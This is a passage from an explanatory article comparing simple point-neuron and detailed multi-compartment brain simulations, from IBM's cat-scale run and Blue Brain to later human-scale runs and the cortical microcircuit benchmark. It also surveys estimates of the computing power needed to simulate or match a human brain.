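Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, put the two projects at opposite extremes of biological detail in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* Simple models may leave out something essential, he wrote, but the number of biological details is nearly infinite and many of them are unknown. He wanted Modha and Markram to compare their models directly to find out how much function the simple neurons lose. He also thought the activity in both models resembled sleep rhythms or epilepsy far more than cat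 behavior, since neither model had senses or a body to control. This criticism is slightly unfair to IBM, which had given its model a visual stimulus.

### Replacing detailed neurons with simple ones

Modha and Markram never ran the comparison that Sejnowski suggested, but Blue Brain later did something close to it with its own model. In *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models* (2016), Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues, including Markram, took the project's reconstruction of a small column of rat cortex and replaced all 31,346 of its multi-compartment neurons with point neurons.

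The researchers first moved all the synapses in each detailed cell model from the branches to the cell body. To compensate for the lost distance, they added filters that delayed the signals by up to 35 milliseconds and weakened some of them by more than 90%. They then fitted a point neuron with 14 parameters to each cell, using 180 seconds of the detailed cell's simulated activity, and tested it on another 60 seconds. About a fifth of the fits failed, and the researchers gave those cells a randomly chosen successful model from the same class.

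As the team raised the calcium concentration, the simplified network went from irregular to synchronised firing at nearly the same point as the original. Individual neurons largely kept their characteristic responses to a simulated whisker touch. Moving the synapses without the filters had shifted the onset of synchrony and produced spurious fast oscillations. The branches' delays therefore clearly mattered, but a simple correction could replace them.

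The point-neuron version lost other features. The response at the centre of the column was about 25% weaker and spread much less to the edges. Correlations between groups of neurons faded over 176 micrometres instead of 284. The match was best near the conditions the team had used for fitting, and the point neurons fired too much when the team reduced the background input.

This result gives each side some support. Point neurons reproduced most of the activity without branches, as Modha would have expected. But Rössert and colleagues could only set the point neurons' parameters because they already had a detailed model to copy. They warn that their method cannot capture nonlinear computation within the branches, and they could not say whether the weaker correlations came from point neurons in general or from their own procedure. They also compared one simulation with another, so the result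 depends on how accurately Blue Brain modeled real cells.

*Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico*, from the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, compares recordings from living animals with a detailed model of 45,000 neurons in one layer of a mouse's primary visual cortex. After "extreme simplification," the model still did satisfactorily on many measurements, but its numerical results matched experiments less closely. The rules for connecting neurons were critical to how well the results matched.

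The institute then modelled all the layers of this area at two levels of detail, with about 230,000 neurons in each version (Arkhipov, Billeh and colleagues, 2020, *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*). The Allen Institute's *About the model* explains that each neuron has a counterpart in the other version with the same position, inputs and targets, so differences in wiring cannot affect the comparison. In the detailed version, only the core, 400 micrometres in radius, has multi-compartment neurons, and simple ones surround it. According to *Brain Modeling ToolKit*, 17,400 filters imitate the thalamus and turn any film into spikes, which lets researchers compare the model with awake mice that watched the same film.

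In the full paper on this work, Yazan Billeh and colleagues (2020) reported that the two versions produced similar distributions of firing rates. This is the cleanest comparison so far of detailed and simple neurons, and it favours the simple ones. But firing rates are a coarse measure, and two networks with the same rates could still differ in the timing of their spikes or in what they can learn. The team had also adjusted both networks to fit experimental data, which would tend to make them more alike.

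Later models from the same line of research suggest that the strength of the synapses matters a great deal. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, from 2026, reports that a network built from biological data had stable activity before training but matched the firing rates of real cells poorly. Its structure alone was therefore not enough to produce the right activity. Training raised the median similarity score from 0.21 to 0.80 for spontaneous activity, and from 0.21 to 0.70 for responses to moving stripes. The trained network still did well when the stripes lasted four times as long as in training.

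*A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* shows that a 51,978-neuron patch of the point-neuron version of Billeh's model can be trained to perform several visual tasks. This comes closer to matching what a brain does than anything IBM or Blue Brain had shown by 2009. But success at a task does not prove that the network does it as a mouse would, since artificial networks with no biological detail also recognise images.

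### How complicated is one neuron?

The best support for Markram comes from studies of single cells. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) reprints a 2021 paper in which Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to imitate it. They fed a simulated neuron random spikes and trained the network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the neuron would fire.

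A network with a single hidden unit was enough to predict the spikes of a simple point neuron with 100 synapses. It needed only the previous 80 milliseconds of input and scored 0.997 on a measure of spike prediction where 1 is perfect. A detailed model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex required a network with five to eight layers. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* reports that the successful network had seven layers of 128 units each.

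Beniaguev and his colleagues traced most of the difference to NMDA receptors, channels that pass much more current when the surrounding membrane is already active. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can therefore reinforce each other. A point neuron has no branches, so it responds the same way to clustered and scattered inputs. When the team removed the NMDA receptors from the detailed model, a network with one hidden layer could imitate it.

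How deep a network must be to imitate a neuron depends on the kind of network, so this result does not mean that one neuron equals a deep network, as people sometimes assume. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) introduced a model neuron with slowly decaying memory units and reported that it matched the same type of detailed cell with a few thousand parameters, where the earlier networks had needed millions. So the cell is more complicated than a point neuron, though much less so than the first result suggested. Human cells may be harder to imitate, since *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, reports that networks of the same size imitate models of human cells less accurately than models of rat cells.

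These experiments show what a cell can do when it receives random input, but not that the brain uses that ability. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, asked a related engineering question: with a fixed number of trainable parameters, is it better to have many simple neurons or fewer complicated ones? They built networks from a version of the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron with adjustable complexity, and trained them to add two spoken digits and to predict the next character in Wikipedia text.

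For a fixed number of parameters, performance dropped steeply when the neurons were very simple, and again when there were very few of them. On the text task, the best network at one parameter count had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each. With four times as many parameters, the best network had 1,024 neurons with 25 units each, so the extra parameters went into both more neurons and more complex ones. Spieler and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason the cortex has complicated neurons. The evidence is indirect, because they trained their networks with machine-learning methods, and a brain is limited by energy and space rather than by parameters. Still, it counts against the assumption that simple units are always the most efficient choice.

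### Estimates of the brain's computing power

The level of detail also determines how much computing power it would take to simulate a human brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University listed eleven levels at which one might copy a brain, from black-box modules down to quantum mechanics. They estimated that a real-time simulation of a human brain would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second with spiking neurons, 10²² with compartments and ion channels added, and 10⁴³ if it followed single molecules. Most participants at a workshop they held thought the necessary level lay between spiking neurons and the cell's metabolism, which was estimated to need 10²⁵ operations per second.

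C2 belongs at the level of spiking neurons and Blue Brain at the next, more detailed level, so on this reckoning the computation required by the two men's approaches differed by a factor of 10,000. That is not far from the factor of 37,000 that Cremonesi and Schürmann found between their simplest and most detailed neurons. For the roughly 16 billion neurons of the human cortex, their figures imply about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with the simplest point neurons and 1.4 × 10²⁰ with multi-compartment ones.

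In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. This can take less computing than copying the brain's workings, because a different mechanism might do the same job. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. His main method was to count the spikes that cross synapses each second and assign 1 to 100 operations to each. With computing inside the neurons and learning included, this gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

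The studies of single neurons affect the upper end of such estimates. If imitating a cell takes a million parameters, and each requires two operations every millisecond, imitating the human cortex would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. With 5,000 parameters per cell, it would take 1.6 × 10¹⁷.

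## What do later claims of brain-scale computing show?

### Two forecasts for 2019

In July 2009, four months before IBM's announcement, Markram told a conference in Oxford that scientists could build a detailed, working artificial human brain within ten years. Modha made a more modest forecast with the same deadline. He wrote on the page that accompanied the cat-scale run that a near real-time simulation at human scale might become possible in 2019. It would need a supercomputer with 4 petabytes of memory and a speed of 1 exaflop/s, or 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second.

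Modha seems to have scaled up the randomly wired run of 2009. It was 4.5% of the size of a human cortex and ran 83 times slower than real time on Dawn, which had a speed of 0.5 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a thousandth of an exaflop/s). Simulating the whole cortex in real time would therefore take

0.5 petaflop/s × 83 ÷ 0.045 ≈ 920 petaflop/s, or about 0.9 exaflop/s.

Modha gave the answer as "over 1". The same method gives 3.2 PB of memory (144 TB ÷ 0.045), which he rounded up to 4 PB.

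The estimate depends heavily on the choice of run. The same calculation gives roughly 7 exaflop/s when it uses the slowdown factor of about 643 for the measured wiring. Both estimates assume that neurons fire only once per second.

Exaflop computers arrived about three years later than Modha's trend lines suggested. In 2019 the fastest supercomputer, Summit in Tennessee, reached about 0.15 exaflop/s. Its successor, Frontier, passed 1 exaflop/s in 2022. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists five exaflop machines, led by LineShine in Shenzhen at 2.2 exaflop/s. The fastest human-scale run described below still fell short of near real-time simulation, taking 65 seconds per simulated second.

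### IBM moves from brains to AI chips

By number of synapses, Modha's team reached human scale well before 2019. In *10¹⁴*, Modha (2012) announced a simulation on Livermore's Sequoia supercomputer with 137 trillion synapses and 530 billion neurons, six times as many neurons as a human brain has. It ran 1,542 times slower than real time. The program, Compass, simulated a design for a computer chip, TrueNorth, rather than a piece of cortex. Each neuron had about 256 synapses, compared with at least 5,485 in C2. The synapses must also have been simpler, because at C2's 16 bytes each they would have needed 2.2 PB of memory, and Sequoia had 1.5 PB.

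The network had 77 regions. A map of the macaque brain guided the connections between regions, and the connections within each region were random. Under the heading "Clarification", Modha wrote that the simulation was not biologically realistic, because the team had abstracted neurons and synapses away from biology to make hardware more useful and cheaper to build and run. The number of synapses came from DARPA's ultimate target for SyNAPSE of 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, which was probably based on estimates for the human brain.

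IBM published the TrueNorth chip in 2014. It had the planned million neurons but only 256 million synapses, a fortieth of the ten billion IBM had planned in 2009, and the chip could not adjust them through learning. IBM did achieve low power, with the chip drawing about 70 milliwatts. But reaching 100 trillion synapses would have taken almost 400,000 chips, and the largest system IBM announced, for the US Air Force, had 64. It is hard to tell how much the cat-scale simulation contributed to a chip whose neurons had so few connections.

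NorthPole, which followed in 2023, runs conventional artificial neural networks, which do not use spikes. Markram had wrongly accused C2 of being such a network. The main idea NorthPole keeps from the brain is placing memory beside the circuits that compute, which saves the energy of moving data back and forth. IBM has since used NorthPole to run large language models.

In 2009 Modha had talked of reverse engineering the brain. In July 2026, in *The Long Arc*, he summed up 22 years of this work at IBM as "AI inference at the frontier of time, space, and energy" (Modha, 2026). Inference means running a trained AI model. The US government had put more than $225 million into the work since 2008. Modha listed the Gordon Bell Prize among the group's honours but did not mention the simulation that won it. On 3 August he announced that he was founder and chief executive of a start-up but gave no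 further details.

### The end of the Blue Brain Project

Markram's forecast helped him raise far more money. In 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project, which he had conceived, for funding of up to $1.3 billion. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its management and narrow aims, and Markram soon lost control of the project. Blue Brain continued separately, mainly with Swiss funding and with the smaller goal of reconstructing a mouse brain. It ended in December 2024 without having simulated a human brain or produced a working simulation of a whole mouse brain.

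The project did produce detailed models of rat cortex. The best known, from 2015, has about 31,000 neurons, and a later one has 4.2 million, roughly one for every 4,000 in the human cortex. The project also published an atlas of the cells in 737 regions of the mouse brain, and a method for generating millions of realistic branching neurons from a few examples. Much of its software is free to use, including CoreNEURON, which lets the simulator NEURON run larger networks in less memory. The project also developed a common file format for brain models with the Allen Institute.

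Markram's ten-year timeline was never realistic. The 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would need about 46 PB of memory at the 2.9 MB per cell that Blue Brain's researchers later measured. LineShine, the fastest computer of 2026, has about 13 PB. Idan Segev, who worked with the project, said in a 2019 talk that its model of the mouse cortex had already become too demanding for the available supercomputers. His colleagues were considering whether to replace each detailed neuron model with an artificial neural network.

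Hardware was also only part of the problem, since nobody had the connectome of a human brain to put into such a model.

### Human scale, by number of neurons

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai avoided the memory problem by using point neurons. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating one second took 65 seconds when neurons fired about seven times per second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times per second. The simulation was much faster than IBM's 2009 runs and had far more neurons.

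Lu and colleagues gave neurons in the cortex an average of 1,000 inputs each, but acknowledged that real ones may have 10,000. Neurons in the cerebellum, which has 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons, got an average of 100 each. Those averages add up to about 24 trillion synapses, half the stated total, so the team may have counted each connection twice, perhaps because it acts through more than one type of receptor. The model also leaves out learning and signal delays.

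Unlike IBM, the team tried to match a particular brain. It took the long-range wiring from scans of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's senior author, then adjusted synapse strengths until the simulated blood-oxygen signal followed the one recorded from Feng at rest. The average correlation between the two signals was 0.93, but this mostly shows that the fitting worked.

A harder test used scans taken while the volunteer rated pictures. The team fitted the model's input to the scans in only one visual area and left the rest of the simulated brain at its resting settings. The correlation between the model and the scans was above 0.98 in that area, but it averaged 0.53 across the brain and was only 0.35 in the brainstem. So activity spread through the model somewhat as it had in the volunteer's brain.

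For the fitting, Lu and colleagues appear to have used a version with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses each. They report that networks of different sizes give highly consistent blood-oxygen signals. If so, a good match with a scan does not show that a model needs 86 billion neurons, because one about 400 times smaller would also match. The smaller version is also more practical to fit. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, a 2026 review, notes that large spiking models are hard to fit to individual people and require too much computing to run repeatedly with different settings.

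The largest of these runs came in September 2026, when Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*, 2026) simulated 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. They again used brain scans for the long-range wiring. The model fits on as few as 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 PB of memory, less than Modha expected to need for the cortex alone.

Part of the saving comes from the synapses, which CerebroSim can recompute whenever a neuron fires rather than store in memory. Eugene Izhikevich almost certainly did the same in 2005. In a test on a small part of the model, recomputing synapses and using a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth. The method rules out learning, but Feng and colleagues left that out anyway. They wrote that biologists do not yet know enough to set the parameters for learning across a whole brain.

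CerebroSim also shows a weakness in Modha's calculation. The run sustained 24 petaflop/s, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. A simulation of a spiking network spends much of its time fetching scattered data from memory and sending small messages, so faster arithmetic helps less than one would expect. Modha's calculation holds only if memory and communication speed up along with the processors.

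The biological evidence is thin. Feng and colleagues plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from one area of cortex under "normal" and "epilepsy" settings, and described the epilepsy spikes as more irregular. They say their simulator makes human-brain models practical for studying disorders and testing treatments. The plots cannot support that claim because they cover fewer than one neuron in ten million.

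### A projection and a mouse

Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* overstated another human-scale claim. It reported that a German team had shown that a network with the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale machine. The numbers come from *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, by Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), where they are only a projection.

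The team ran its largest network on a different computer, Leonardo in Italy, using 1,024 graphics processors. It had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, less than a third as many synapses as IBM's 2009 network. Leonardo's rules did not allow bigger jobs. To estimate what larger networks would need, the team had four processors each build their share of one and measured the memory and time this took, without simulating any activity. Golosio and colleagues distinguish these "estimated" results from the "simulated" ones. The network was also a standard test case, with two populations of neurons connected at random, so even a full run on JUPITER would match the cortex only in size.

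The most detailed of the recent simulations is much smaller. In 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated a mouse's cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku with 9 million multi-compartment neurons and 26 billion synapses. They took the cell properties and wiring from the institute's databases. The simulation has about as many neurons as IBM's first mouse-scale run in 2006 and half as many synapses, but its level of detail is closer to what Markram wanted.

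Liarokapis's blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) gives a slowdown of about 32 times. Yet the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) compares watching the simulation to "watching biology in real time" and calls it a "virtual copy" of the cortex. In the same press release, Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side, more carefully called it "only the first step". The model was at rest, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Neither announcement reports a comparison of its activity with recordings from mice.

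Golosio and colleagues also ran a model of 32 visual areas in the macaque, which shows how much computing power the detail in the mouse cortex model requires. The macaque model has nearly as many synapses as the mouse model, 24 billion, but treats each neuron as a single point. It ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 graphics processors, whereas the mouse cortex took 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes.

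| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Slowdown | Neuron model | Source of wiring | Checked against biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2, measured wiring, 2009 | 1.617 billion | 8.87 trillion | about 643 per hertz | Point | Statistics from cat visual cortex | Response delays and rhythms |
| Compass, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 | Point, as on the TrueNorth chip | Macaque map between regions, chance within them | Realism not claimed |
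| Fudan's Digital Brain, 2022 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 | Point | One man's brain scans | His scans, apparently with a smaller version |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | about 32 | Multi-compartment | Allen Institute databases | No test of activity announced |
| JUPITER projection, 2025 | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Not run | Point | Random | Nothing |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | – | Point | Brain scans | Spike plots of 5,638 neurons, described in words |

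Makers of neuromorphic computers also advertise their machines by neuron count. Intel listed 1.15 billion neurons for Hala Point in 2024, and Zhejiang University listed more than 2 billion for Darwin Monkey in 2025. These figures are the maximum number of neurons the hardware can hold. Both machines can hold only about a hundred synapses per neuron or fewer.

### A square millimetre of cortex

Thomas Nowotny, who develops simulators at the University of Sussex, accepted that simulations may reach the size of a brain, but Tangermann quotes him as saying that "we can't make simulations of the brain". Markus Diesmann, who leads the JUPITER work, argued in the same article that size matters because large networks can do things that small ones cannot.

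Diesmann's earlier work shows more precisely why size matters. In 2014 he and Tobias Potjans published a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of its surface, with roughly 100,000 point neurons and a billion synapses. Each neuron has about 10,000 synapses and connects to about a tenth of the others. In a much smaller network, a modeller has to give each neuron fewer synapses or connect the neurons more densely than in a brain, and either change can alter the activity. A model of a square millimetre is large enough to avoid both changes. Larger models can still show how areas of the brain interact, but they aren't necessary for giving each neuron enough local connections.

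The model became the standard test for spiking simulators, though no organisation declared it one. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes both Diesmann and Nowotny, reviews the results. A team's speed counts only after it has shown that its spikes have the same statistics as the reference data. Otherwise anyone could go faster by computing less accurately. This tests whether a computer solves the model's equations properly, not whether the model is right about the cortex. Senk and colleagues say the model reproduces irregular firing at plausible rates but can explain only a limited amount.

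In 2014, simulating one second of the network's activity took several minutes. By 2018, published simulations ran about 2 to 20 times slower than real time. In 2019, SpiNNaker, a computer built at the University of Manchester from large numbers of low-power processors, ran the network in real time. In 2023, a cluster of 35 programmable chips ran it 20 times faster than real time. The energy used each time a spike crossed a synapse fell from as much as 10 microjoules to about 0.05 microjoules, although a brain uses at least 60,000 times less. These figures can be compared with one another, unlike those in the table above, because all the teams ran the same network.

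A simulator can pass even this test without storing individual synapses, because the correlations between neurons stay the same if a programmer replaces all the synaptic strengths in a population with their average. Learning, however, requires individual synapses. Senk and colleagues ask teams that use this shortcut to disclose it.

They would like simulations to run 100 times faster than real time, because learning and development take minutes, hours or longer. They write that researchers still cannot study such changes in networks larger than the square millimetre, even with the best simulators. The synapses in IBM's cat-scale network could learn, but simulating one hour of learning with the measured wiring, at one spike per neuron per second, would have taken Dawn 27 days.
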